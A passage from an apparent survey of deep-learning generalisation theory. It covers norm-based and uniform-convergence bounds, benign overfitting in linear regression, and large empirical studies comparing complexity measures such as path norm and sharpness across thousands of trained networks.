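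In very deep networks, low norm and low rank come closer to describing the same bias. Timor and colleagues considered data that a ReLU network of depth $k$ can fit with layers of Frobenius norm at most $B$. They proved that in the minimum-norm fit of depth $k'>k$, the ratio of spectral to Frobenius norm, averaged over the layers, is at least $B^{-k/k'}$. This assumes non-negative labels and at least one example with an input of length at most 1 and a label of at least 1. With $B=4$, $k=3$ and $k'=30$, the average ratio is at least 0.87, close to the value of 1 that rank-1 matrices would give. The extra layers only have to pass along a single number, which rank-1 layers can do with a small norm. For classification they proved a similar lower bound, which approaches about 0.71 as depth grows.

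In these theorems, low rank follows from a small norm, so they apply to training with weight decay or to gradient flow that reaches the maximum margin. Gradient flow on squared error is not guaranteed to find a solution with a small norm.

Work from 2025 and 2026 still finds a bias towards low rank, but also limits to it. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) finds that deep ReLU networks initialised near zero, where the gradient vanishes, have a low-rank bias as they first move away. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, find that depth alone pushes deep linear networks towards low rank when they are trained on cross-entropy with orthogonal inputs and no weight decay. With random initial weights, however, greater width pushes these networks towards higher rank.

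Initialisation also affects the norm of the trained weights. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) trained two-layer ReLU networks of different widths on 32 orthogonal inputs with random labels. When the initial weights were around $10^{-30}$, the squared norm of the trained weights approached the smallest possible value as width increased. With PyTorch's default initialisation for linear layers, the squared norm kept increasing with width.

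## The objection to uniform convergence and the replies, 2019 onward

A norm-based bound can explain generalisation only if, like the generalisation gap, it shrinks as the training set grows. Bounds built from layer norms and path norms divide by a power of the number of training examples $n$, but the norms in the numerator can also depend on $n$. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured this dependence in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* and argued that uniform convergence itself is the problem.

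### Bounds that grow with the training set

They trained fully connected networks, five layers deep and 1,024 units wide, on MNIST training sets of different sizes. They used SGD with a step size of 0.1 and one example per step, and stopped each run once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

| Quantity | Growth with $n$ |
|---|---|
| Test error | $n^{-0.43}$ |
| Distance of the weights from initialisation | at least $n^{0.4}$ |
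| Product of the layers' spectral norms | $n$ |
| Spectral-norm bounds on the generalisation gap | at least $n^{0.68}$ |

The last row covers the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and its PAC-Bayes counterpart. With 16 times as many examples, the test error falls by a factor of about 3.3, while the bounds grow by a factor of at least 6.6. A bound that counts parameters is far too large, but it shrinks as $n$ grows.

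The exponents fit the formula. The PAC-Bayes bound multiplies the product of spectral norms by the distance each layer has moved, relative to that layer's spectral norm. If the five layers contribute equally to the growth of the product, each spectral norm grows like $n^{0.2}$, and so does the relative distance. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives a bound that grows like $n^{1+0.2-0.5}=n^{0.7}$.

Nagarajan and Kolter found that the bounds still grew with the sample size $n$ when they used larger margin thresholds. The growth was not specific to cross-entropy, which pushes the weights towards infinity, because the distance from initialisation also grew with squared error. Training might have stayed within a small region centred somewhere other than the initial weights, but two networks trained from the same start on independent samples also ended up further apart as $n$ grew. The bounds behaved better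 with larger batches, so their growth depends on how one trains the network.

### A classifier that fails on a mirrored dataset

Existing proofs bound the difference between test and training error in both directions, for every function in a class. Nagarajan and Kolter made this class as small as possible to get the tightest bound. For any collection of datasets with total probability at least $1-\delta$, they kept only the classifiers that the training algorithm outputs on those datasets. They then constructed a problem in which the bound is useless even for this smaller class.

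Each input has a few signal coordinates and $D$ noise coordinates. The signal part is $2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$, with $n$ the number of training examples. The noise part $\xi$ is Gaussian with variance $32/D$ per coordinate, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase the sum of $y$ times its score over the training examples. Its weights become $2nu$ on the signal coordinates and $\sum_iy_i\xi_i$ on the noise coordinates.

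On any input, the signal contributes $2nu\cdot2u=4$ to $y$ times the score. On a new input, the noise contribution is random, with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$. On a training input, the weights contain that input's own noise vector, which adds its squared length, 32. With $D=1{,}024\,n$, the results are as follows.

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | $y\times$ score |
|---|---|---|---|
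| New | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | about 36 |
| Training, with the noise part negated | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | about −28 |

The classifier fits the training set perfectly and gets about 3 in 100,000 new inputs wrong. But it misclassifies every example in a mirrored copy of the training set, where each example keeps its label and signal but has its noise negated.

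Gaussian noise is symmetric, so a mirrored dataset is as likely as the original. Suppose we discard datasets with total probability $\delta\le1/4$. Their mirror images also have probability at most $1/4$, so with probability at least $1/2$ a dataset and its mirror image both remain. Training on almost every such dataset gives a classifier with a tiny test error $\varepsilon$ and an error of 1 on the mirror image. A two-sided bound that holds for all remaining classifiers on all remaining datasets must therefore be at least $1-\varepsilon$. Discarding the mirror images does not help, because each one is an equally valid training set for another classifier in the class.

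The ordinary margin bound for linear predictors fails here too. The weight norm $B$ is about $6\sqrt n$, the input length $R$ is about 5.7 and the training margin $\gamma$ is about 36, so the term $2BR/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ is about 1.9 for every $n$.

A similar failure appeared in a ReLU network whose inputs had no separate noise coordinates. The inputs had 1,000 dimensions and lay on two spheres with radii 1 and 1.1, one for each class. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on between 4,096 and 65,536 examples, and its test error fell like $n^{-0.5}$. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The new dataset was again as likely as the original, but the network misclassified all of it. They conjectured that SGD on deep networks finds decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny fluctuations near the training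 points. Their results leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

### One-sided bounds and simpler surrogates

A generalisation guarantee can be one-sided, since it only needs to limit how far test error exceeds training error. The mirrored dataset gives a classifier with a low test error and a high error on some other sample, which Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, call "not a particularly concerning failure mode". A construction like this cannot rule out a one-sided bound, because if an algorithm generalises, we can keep only the datasets on which its output has a low test error, and a one-sided bound then holds automatically. That bound would be a circular explanation, however, and Nagarajan and Kolter note that existing techniques, including PAC-Bayes,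 are in effect two-sided.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, kept two-sided bounds but applied them to a simpler predictor, called a surrogate. For a trained predictor $h$ and a surrogate $Q$, the generalisation gap of $h$ splits into three parts:

$$\big[\text{test}(h)-\text{test}(Q)\big]+\big[\text{test}(Q)-\text{train}(Q)\big]+\big[\text{train}(Q)-\text{train}(h)\big].$$

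Uniform convergence is needed only for the middle part. A good surrogate fits the training data slightly worse than $h$ but comes from a much simpler class.

They tested the idea on a classification problem modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's. The inputs are strings of bits, and the trained classifier is wrong only on the exact opposites of its training inputs (all bits flipped), so it is almost perfect on new data. The surrogate redraws the first $k$ bits of every training input at random each time it makes a prediction. This leaves the expected test error unchanged but lowers the error on the dataset of opposites from 100% to about $2^{-k}$. With 1,000 training examples of 100 bits each, redrawing 20 bits per example gives a bound of 1.4% on the generalisation gap of the original classifier.

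The method works when one can identify a harmless part of the predictor and prove that it is harmless without using uniform convergence. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear problem, setting the noise weights to zero gives an obvious surrogate, but one still needs a separate proof that these weights hardly change the score on new inputs.

### Overfitting that does little harm

Deep networks can fit wrong labels exactly and still predict reasonably well. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when the minimum-norm exact fit in linear regression, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero, also predicts well despite noisy labels. They call overfitting benign when the test error still approaches the lowest possible value.

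The simplest case, which Zhou and colleagues analyse, has a few signal coordinates with variance 1 and $D$ "junk" coordinates with variance $\lambda/D$ each. The labels depend only on the signal, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. When $D$ is much larger than $n$, the junk parts of the training inputs are almost perpendicular to one another, and each has squared length close to $\lambda$. The minimum-norm solution can then fit the noise $e_i$ in each label separately, by adding $e_i/\lambda$ times the junk part of that example to the weights. This has two consequences:

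- The squared norm of the junk weights is about $n\sigma^2/\lambda$.
- On a new input, the junk weights add an error of variance $(n\sigma^2/\lambda)(\lambda/D)=\sigma^2n/D$.

With 1,000 examples and a million junk coordinates, memorising all the noise raises the test error by only about 0.1% of $\sigma^2$. The signal weights are close to those of ordinary regression with a penalty of $\lambda$ on the squared norm, so $\lambda$ must be small compared with $n$.

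For general data, let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Up to constants, the noise adds

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac kn+\frac n{R_k}\Big),\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of leading directions for which the variances of the remaining directions add up to at least a constant times $n\lambda_{k+1}$. The effective rank $R_k$ measures how many directions share the remaining variance, and it equals $D$ when $D$ directions share it equally. Bartlett and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds, so overfitting is benign only if there are far more unimportant directions than examples. This condition is narrow for a fixed distribution with infinitely many dimensions. For example, if $\lambda_i=i^{-\alpha}(\ln(i+1))^{-\beta}$, it holds only for $\alpha=1$ and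 $\beta>1$. It is much easier to satisfy when the number of dimensions is finite and grows faster than $n$.

For this problem, Negrea and colleagues use a surrogate, the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. It belongs to a class in which uniform convergence holds, and they calculate the effect of the noise separately.

### Low norm and zero training error together

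Zhou and colleagues asked whether uniform convergence could have predicted benign overfitting. Two-sided bounds cannot, for much the same reason as before. Suppose the labels are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Negating all the inputs negates the minimum-norm solution, so the solution fitted to the negated sample predicts $-y_i$ on the original sample. Its squared error there is $4\sigma^2$, while its test error is close to $\sigma^2$. A two-sided bound that covers only the algorithm's own outputs must therefore be at least $3\sigma^2$. Among all weight vectors no longer than the minimum-norm solution, the largest gap between training and test error grows without limit as $n$ increases.

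They then considered only the weights in the ball that fit the training data exactly. This excludes the solution from the negated sample, which does not fit the original sample. In the junk-feature setting, they proved that among all exact fits with norm at most $\alpha$ times the minimum, the worst test error approaches $\alpha^2\sigma^2$. A solution with a norm 10% above the minimum therefore has a test error of at most $1.21\,\sigma^2$ in the limit. This guarantee needs both a low norm and an exact fit. It matters in practice because training seldom finds the exact minimum-norm solution.

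They also proposed a general formula: the test error of any exact fit with norm at most $B$ should be at most about

$$\frac{B^2\,\mathbb E\|x\|_2^2}{n}.$$

This formula is the square of the $BR/\sqrt n$ in the norm bound for linear predictors. In the junk-feature setting with one signal coordinate, $B^2$ is about $n\sigma^2/\lambda$ and $\mathbb E\|x\|_2^2$ is $1+\lambda$, so the formula gives $\sigma^2(1+1/\lambda)$, or $1.01\,\sigma^2$ for $\lambda=100$. The prediction is right only if the constant in front is 1. A general bound of almost the same form existed in 2010, but with a factor of $200{,}000\log^3n$.

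Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved the formula for Gaussian inputs with any covariance, up to a factor that tends to 1. They also showed that the minimum-norm solution is about as long as the true weights $w^*$ plus $\sigma\sqrt{n/T}$, where $T$ is the total variance of the unimportant directions. Putting this length into the bound limits the test error to roughly

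$$\Big(\sigma+\|w^*\|_2\sqrt{T/n}\Big)^2,$$

which tends to $\sigma^2$ under conditions slightly weaker than those of Bartlett and colleagues. With $\sigma=\|w^*\|_2=1$ and $T=10$, it is 1.21 for 1,000 examples and 1.02 for 100,000. This is the clearest case in which a norm-based bound predicts the test error of an overfitted model correctly, constant included.

Bartlett and Long, in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020), proved an apparently opposite result about error bounds that depend only on the learned predictor and the sample size. If such a bound is valid for a broad enough set of distributions and meets a condition on how it varies with the sample size, it must be too large by a constant for some distribution where overfitting is harmless. Koehler and colleagues explain that the two results are compatible because the bounds Bartlett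 and Long rule out cannot use the fact that the training error is zero.

The restriction to Gaussian inputs matters for some norms. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, studied exact fits with the smallest $\ell_p$ norm when the input coordinates are independent but not necessarily Gaussian. For every $p>1$, including the $\ell_\infty$ norm associated with sign descent and Adam, overfitting is benign under suitable conditions. For $p=1$, benign overfitting can fail, although Koehler and colleagues had proved it in some Gaussian settings. When the inputs are scaled random signs, the excess test error grows at least like $\sigma^2\log n$ with constant probability.

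The conditions for $\ell_\infty$ are also much stricter than those for $\ell_2$. With 1,000 examples and a million coordinates available to absorb the noise, Barzilai and Shamir's condition requires each of these coordinates to have a variance well below $10^{-3}$ for $\ell_2$ and well below $10^{-9}$ for $\ell_\infty$.

All these results are for linear regression, but Zhou and colleagues suggest that their method, which replaces the search for the worst exact fit with a simpler dual problem, could still give upper bounds for other models.

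### No bound is tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved a limit on every kind of generalisation bound, whether or not it uses norms. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true test error for all training algorithms and all data distributions. They first considered bounds computed only from the training set and the learned function, which in their view include the usual norm-based ones.

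Suppose a model class can label $d$ points in every possible way, and the training set contains at most half of them. In one situation, an algorithm always outputs the same function, which happens to be the true rule, so its test error is 0. In another, the true rule is random, and the algorithm picks at random among the functions that fit the training set. It is wrong on about half of the points it has not seen, so its test error is at least about $1/4$. Someone who has only the learned function and the training set cannot tell which situation they are in, so any estimate of the test error must be off by at least about $1/8$ in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues proved that this happens for a large fraction of the combinations of algorithm and distribution, not just for a few contrived ones.

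A bound that also takes the training algorithm into account can do better, but Gastpar and colleagues proved that no such bound is tight on every distribution if the algorithm learns certain rich sets of functions well. Their example is the parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among some chosen input bits is odd. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned parity has a test error of either 0 or $1/2$, and the training data may not be enough to tell which.

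These theorems imply that a tight bound for an overparameterised model must rely on assumptions about the data or the algorithm, as the benign-overfitting results do. They do not show that any particular bound is loose for any particular network. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others may doubt whether uniform tightness matters or whether the theorems apply to existing bounds.

### Non-vacuous bounds by other routes

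The tightest computable guarantees for practical networks do not use weight norms. Apart from PAC-Bayes bounds, two approaches dominate:

- Model-compression bounds apply to networks that one can store in very few bits.
- Sample-compression bounds apply to networks that one can reconstruct from a small part of the training set.

Like PAC-Bayes, both usually require changing the network or its training. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, avoid this by training a second network, the surrogate, that has a tight guarantee. They then count how often the two networks disagree on unlabelled data. The test error of the original network is at most that of the surrogate plus the rate of disagreement and a small allowance for sampling.

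They applied this to a convolutional network on MNIST, with a test error of 0.50%, and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with a test error of 5.84%.

| Guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random subset of the data | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Surrogate with few bits (model compression) | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Surrogate with random weights (PAC-Bayes) | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Norm-based bound from 2023 | $3\times10^8$% | $4\times10^{21}$% |

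On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate has an error bound of 20.2%, and disagreement with the original network adds another 15 points. The method also gave error bounds below 50%, the level of random guessing, for versions of the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2 that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative.

These numbers certify that a network generalises but explain little about why. The best row relies on a surrogate trained on one part of the data and tested on the rest, which is close to an ordinary held-out test. For the compressed and random-weight surrogates on CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues first trained a ResNet18 on at least half of the training set, and the compressed surrogate hardly improved after that. The disagreement step also needs data that the original network has not seen. The last part of Nagarajan's 2021 thesis similarly replaces complexity measures with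 a method that estimates generalisation from unlabelled data.

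## Large-scale tests on trained networks, 2019 onward

Most norm-based bounds for practical networks are vacuous, so comparing them with measured error rates can't test them. Researchers have instead tested whether the norms rise and fall with the generalisation gap. Early tests used a few networks and varied one or two things, such as the width or the labels. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 complexity measures on thousands of networks.

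### 2,187 networks and two scores

Jiang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 using every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser (SGD with momentum, Adam or RMSProp). This gave $3^7=2{,}187$ networks. Five repetitions and a further run on SVHN brought the total above 10,000 and led to the same conclusions.

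Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01. If every network had trained for the same number of steps, some would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the generalisation gap. Fewer than 5% of the networks failed to reach a loss of 0.01, and the analysis excludes them.

To score a measure, one can take every pair of networks and check whether the network with the larger value also has the larger gap. Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$ is the share of pairs for which this is true minus the share for which it is false. For $N$ networks with measures $\mu_i$ and gaps $g_i$,

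$$\tau=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\operatorname{sign}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i-g_j).$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 if the complexity measure and the generalisation gap rank the networks in the same order, −1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. If three networks have measures 10, 20 and 30 and gaps of 5%, 9% and 7%, the rankings agree on two pairs of networks and disagree on one, so $\tau=(2-1)/3=1/3$.

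A high $\tau$ does not show that the measure explains the gap, because a training setting might affect the two separately instead of changing the gap through the measure. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary measure that depends only on a network's depth and orders networks of equal depth at random. Because depth strongly affected the gap in their networks, this measure would reach $\tau=0.362$.

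Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed a score $\Psi$ that compares only networks differing in a single setting. For example, the 2,187 networks contain 729 groups of three that differ only in depth. They calculated $\tau$ within each group, averaged it over the groups for each setting, and then averaged over the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores just 0.11 on $\Psi$, because it cannot rank networks that differ only in one of the other six settings. Averaging over settings prevents one influential setting from dominating the score, but the setting that changes within a group can still affect the measure and the generalisation gap separately. They call $\Psi$ only a "small step" towards identifying causes.

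### Norms against sharpness

The main alternative to norms in this comparison was sharpness, which describes how quickly the training error rises when the weights change. In the best-scoring variant, each weight may change by up to a fraction $\alpha$ of its own size, and the changes are chosen together to raise the training error as much as possible. The measure is $1/\alpha$ for the largest $\alpha$ that keeps this error at or below 10%. A network that tolerates changes of 20% has a sharpness of 5, and one that tolerates only 5% has a sharpness of 20.

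| Measure | Overall $\tau$ | Single-setting average $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Frobenius norm of all weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness (best variant) | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

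The spectral bound, which resembles that of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, ranked only about 23% of pairs of networks correctly, so predicting that the network with the larger bound would generalise better would have been right more often. The path norm ranked about 69% correctly. When networks differed in only one setting, sharpness did better than the true generalisation gap with a little noise added.

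| Setting that changes | Spectral bound | Distance from initialisation | Path norm | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | −0.262 | −0.317 | 0.252 | 0.570 |
| Dropout | −0.762 | −0.833 | 0.270 | 0.148 |
| Learning rate | −0.665 | −0.718 | 0.049 | 0.762 |
| Depth | −0.908 | 0.526 | 0.934 | 0.824 |
| Optimiser | −0.131 | −0.214 | 0.153 | 0.297 |
| Weight decay | −0.073 | −0.669 | 0.338 | 0.741 |
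| Width | −0.240 | −0.166 | 0.178 | 0.269 |

Much of the path norm's success came from depth. Without the depth row, its average falls from 0.31 to 0.21, while that of sharpness falls only from 0.52 to 0.46. Deeper networks generalised better in this experiment and had smaller path norms, but across pretrained ImageNet networks the path norm roughly increases with depth. Its success with depth may therefore be specific to the architectures in this experiment.

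The other norms fail most clearly on dropout. More dropout usually shrank the generalisation gap, but it also increased the Frobenius norm, the distance from initialisation and the spectral bound. Several bounds measure the weights from their starting point to make the result smaller, yet the distance from initialisation correlated negatively with the gap. The correlation was also negative among networks trained without weight decay, so the cause is not just that weight decay pulls the weights towards zero and away from where they started.

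Jiang and colleagues estimated how much comparing a measure's values for two networks reveals about which has the larger generalisation gap, given up to two of the networks' settings. The spectral bound scored highest among the norm-based measures because the test ignores the direction of the relationship, so a measure that reliably ranks networks backwards can still score well. Most of the information the spectral bound provided was about depth.

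### Changing the data and changing the training

These results can be reconciled with the AlexNet experiments of 2017, in which the spectral measure was much larger for random labels than for true ones. Those experiments changed the labels and kept the training procedure the same, while Jiang and colleagues changed the training procedure and kept the data the same. A network that fits random labels often has to give similar images very different scores, which requires large spectral norms relative to the margins. Dropout or a larger learning rate can increase the norms without making the labels any harder to fit.

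The two experiments also differ in how far apart their generalisation gaps are. Random labels raised the gap of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues' small Inception network from 0.14 to 0.90. The gaps in the 2,187 networks must be much closer together, since noise of 2 percentage points lowers $\tau$ from 1 to 0.714. A measure can separate networks trained on real labels from those trained on random labels and still rank similar networks in the wrong order. Jiang and colleagues consider tests with random labels potentially misleading, because such data are artificial and the conclusions may not apply to ordinary training.

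### Judging measures by their worst case

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to judging theories of generalisation by their average performance. They argued that a theory should work in every situation it claims to cover, and that a good average can hide situations in which it always fails.

Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different learning rates, depths, widths and training set sizes. Each test compared two configurations that differed in one respect. They trained each configuration with ten random seeds, which gave 100 pairs of networks per test. The sign error of a measure is the share of these pairs that it ranks wrongly. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they left out configurations whose test errors were too close to distinguish from sampling noise. They evaluated 24 measures on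 more than 1.6 million pairs.

Every measure had a sign error of 100% in at least one comparison. The results depended on what changed:

- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew. Some bounds based on Frobenius norms rose instead, mostly in shallow, narrow networks, much as Nagarajan and Kolter had found for spectral bounds.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.
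- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most comparisons. Some PAC-Bayes measures related to sharpness did well in part of the range, for example when depth went from 3 to 4, but the same measure failed completely from 4 to 5.
- **Width.** Every measure had a worst-case error close to 100%. The networks were so overparameterised that width hardly affected the test error, and only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after the noise filter.

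Dziugaite and colleagues' findings for learning rate and depth conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues, who reported path norm scores of 0.049 for learning rate and 0.934 for depth. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that did much better than chance on depth, even on average. They point out that most of the earlier networks used dropout and theirs did not, that the ranges of the settings differed, and that the noise filter changes the error rates considerably. Both studies found that the path norm and sharpness-based measures did well on average and that spectral measures did badly. The overall ranking is therefore fairly robust, but a claim that a norm tracks one particular setting needs support from more than one set of networks.

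### The same test error with very different norms

Rankings do not show how much a measure changes. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures are fragile, meaning that they can change drastically after small changes in training that barely affect the test error. They focus on the path norm because many researchers regard it as the best norm-based measure. They trained ResNet-50 on 100 to 50,000 FashionMNIST images.

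| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm with few examples | As the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | about $10^5$ | falls steadily, faster than the test error |
| Adam, 0.01 | about $10^{-1}$ | neither steadily rises nor steadily falls |
| Adam, 0.001 | $10^5$ to $10^6$ | falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error was similar in all three cases. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove the differences.

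The path norm's response to wrong labels was equally unstable. With 10,000 training images and SGD with momentum, a learning rate of 0.001 made the path norm fall as the share of wrong labels rose, while a learning rate of 0.1 made it increase. Adam produced a similar reversal between learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01. The path norm can therefore pass or fail even the more lenient test, in which only the data change, depending on the training procedure.

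These runs continued after the networks had fitted the training data, which probably contributed to the differences. With SGD, training accuracy reached 100% at about epoch 27, and the path norm then slowly declined. With Adam at the same learning rate, training accuracy reached 100% at about epoch 114, and the path norm rose from about $10^{-2}$ to 1 over the course of training. Stopping every run at the same loss, as Jiang and colleagues did, removes some of this drift.

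Zhang and Louis also collected runs that stopped at a common point, either 100% training accuracy or a loss of 0.01. The runs covered two datasets, three architectures, two optimisers, seven learning rates and eight seeds. The table shows the factor by which each measure typically differs between two runs whose test errors are within 1 percentage point of each other.

| Measure | Typical factor |
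|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| Sharpness, with random changes relative to each weight's size | 1.3 |
| Frobenius norm of all weights | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialisation | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | $10^{28}$ |

The path norm's typical factor of 2.9 is far smaller than the six orders of magnitude in the ResNet-50 curves, which are an extreme case. The product of spectral norms is unstable mainly in deep networks, where small differences in each layer multiply. For the shallower Network-in-Network architecture, its factor is about 38 on CIFAR-10 and about 2,600 on FashionMNIST. The parameter count scores perfectly on stability but is one of the worst explanations of generalisation, so stability alone is weak evidence for a measure, as Zhang and Louis also point out.

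### An explanation from linear regression

Linear regression is a simple model of how the optimiser could change the behaviour of a norm. When there are more coordinates than examples, training can be modelled as selecting the exact fit with the smallest $\ell_p$ norm, where $p$ is between 1 and 2 and depends on the implicit bias. In *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, Zhang and Louis (2025) worked out how the $\ell_r$ norm of this fit, with $r$ from 1 to $p$, changes with the number of examples $n$ when the inputs are Gaussian and the number of coordinates grows in proportion to $n$.

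The learned weights are of two kinds. A few coordinates carry the true signal, and once $n$ is large enough their weights settle at a constant size. The remaining coordinates, of the order of $n$ in number, only help to fit the noise and the part of the signal that the others miss. Each of their weights shrinks like $n^{-1/(2(p-1))}$, but there are more and more of them. Together they contribute

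$$\Big(n\cdot n^{-r/(2(p-1))}\Big)^{1/r}=n^{\frac1r-\frac1{2(p-1)}}$$

to the $\ell_r$ norm. This grows with $n$ if $r$ is less than $2(p-1)$ and shrinks if $r$ is greater, in which case the norm levels off at a value set by the signal. For instance, the $\ell_{1.1}$ norm levels off if $p=1.5$, because the threshold is 1. If $p=1.9$, the threshold is 1.8 and the same norm grows like $n^{0.35}$. Someone who does not know which $p$ the training procedure favours cannot tell which behaviour to expect.

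In experiments with diagonal linear networks, in which each effective weight is a product of several parameters, the size of the initial weights determined the effective $p$, and the norms followed the same pattern. Zhang and Louis suggest by analogy, without a derivation, that the optimiser and the learning rate may shift the implicit bias of ResNet-50 in a similar way. However, norms in the regression model grow or level off, whereas the path norm of ResNet-50 fell by four orders of magnitude in one case. Their formula divides by $\sqrt n$, which explains part of the fall, but going from 100 to 50,000 examples accounts for a factor of only about 22.

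### Inflating the norm without changing the predictor

A further experiment separates the size of the weights from the predictions completely. In a network with normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by $c>0$ often leaves the output unchanged. Differentiating $\mathcal L(c\theta)=\mathcal L(\theta)$ gives

$$\nabla\mathcal L(c\theta)=\frac1c\nabla\mathcal L(\theta),$$

so weights that are $c$ times as long have a gradient $c$ times as small. To keep every update in proportion to the weights, the learning rate must be $c^2$ times as large.

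Zhang and Louis, extending a 2019 result by Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora, proved that the weights can be scaled up throughout a run of SGD with momentum without changing the network's predictions at any step. If the learning rate grows by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$ at every step, for a suitable $\alpha<1$, and the weight decay changes to match, the weights at step $t$ are exactly $\alpha^{-t}$ times those of the ordinary run. With a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005, $\alpha=0.9995$ satisfies the theorem's conditions. After 10,000 steps the weights are then about 149 times as large, and a product of norms over three layers is more than 3 million times as large.

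On MNIST, with a fully connected network that had a normalisation step after each hidden layer, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude as $\alpha$ moved away from 1, while the test error barely changed. Norms computed from the raw weights of normalised networks can therefore be misleading. The problem is smaller if one first folds batch normalisation into the neighbouring weights, as Jiang and colleagues did, because the normalisation divides by a number that grows with the weights.

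Zhang and Louis recommend measures of functions instead of weights. Their example is a PAC-Bayes bound that depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. The bound was non-vacuous, ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in order of difficulty, and increased with label noise. However, it depends only on the architecture and the data, so it cannot explain any effect of the optimiser. They compute it by approximating the network with an infinitely wide one, which also leaves out feature learning.

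### Tests on altered images

The studies so far measured the gap on new images of the same kind as the training images. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) also tested networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted copies of the CIFAR-10 test images, and CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of small perturbations. They trained three kinds of convolutional network for 100 epochs with many combinations of settings. The table shows $\Psi$ averaged over the three architectures, where the gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on the images being tested.

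| Measure | Ordinary test images | Corrupted images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path norm | 0.138 | −0.017 | −0.058 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.060 | −0.077 | −0.116 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.130 | 0.001 | −0.056 |
| Sharpness | 0.125 | 0.190 | 0.292 |

The path norm's modest success disappears on the altered images, while sharpness becomes more useful. Even on ordinary images, both measures score much lower than in 2019. One difference is that these runs stopped after a fixed number of epochs, so the networks did not all reach the same training loss. On the altered images, many measures did no better than chance at comparisons between learning rates.

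Nakai and colleagues also used the measures to choose networks. They scored each choice from 0, for the network with the smallest gap on the altered images, to 1, for the one with the largest. The best sharpness measure averaged 0.132, compared with 0.178 for accuracy on held-out ordinary images and 0.394 for random choice. The uncertainty ranges for the sharpness and accuracy results overlap. The study covers only fairly small convolutional networks and artificial alterations, and a small gap does not guarantee high accuracy, since a network with poor training accuracy can also have one.

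### Whether ranking is a fair test of a bound

One defence of norm-based bounds is that correlation across training settings is the wrong test for them. A bound is an upper limit, so it can be correct without ranking networks in the right order. If two networks have generalisation gaps of 5% and 8%, bounds of 90% and 40% are both valid, although they rank the networks the wrong way round. The spectral bound's negative correlation therefore does not contradict any theorem.

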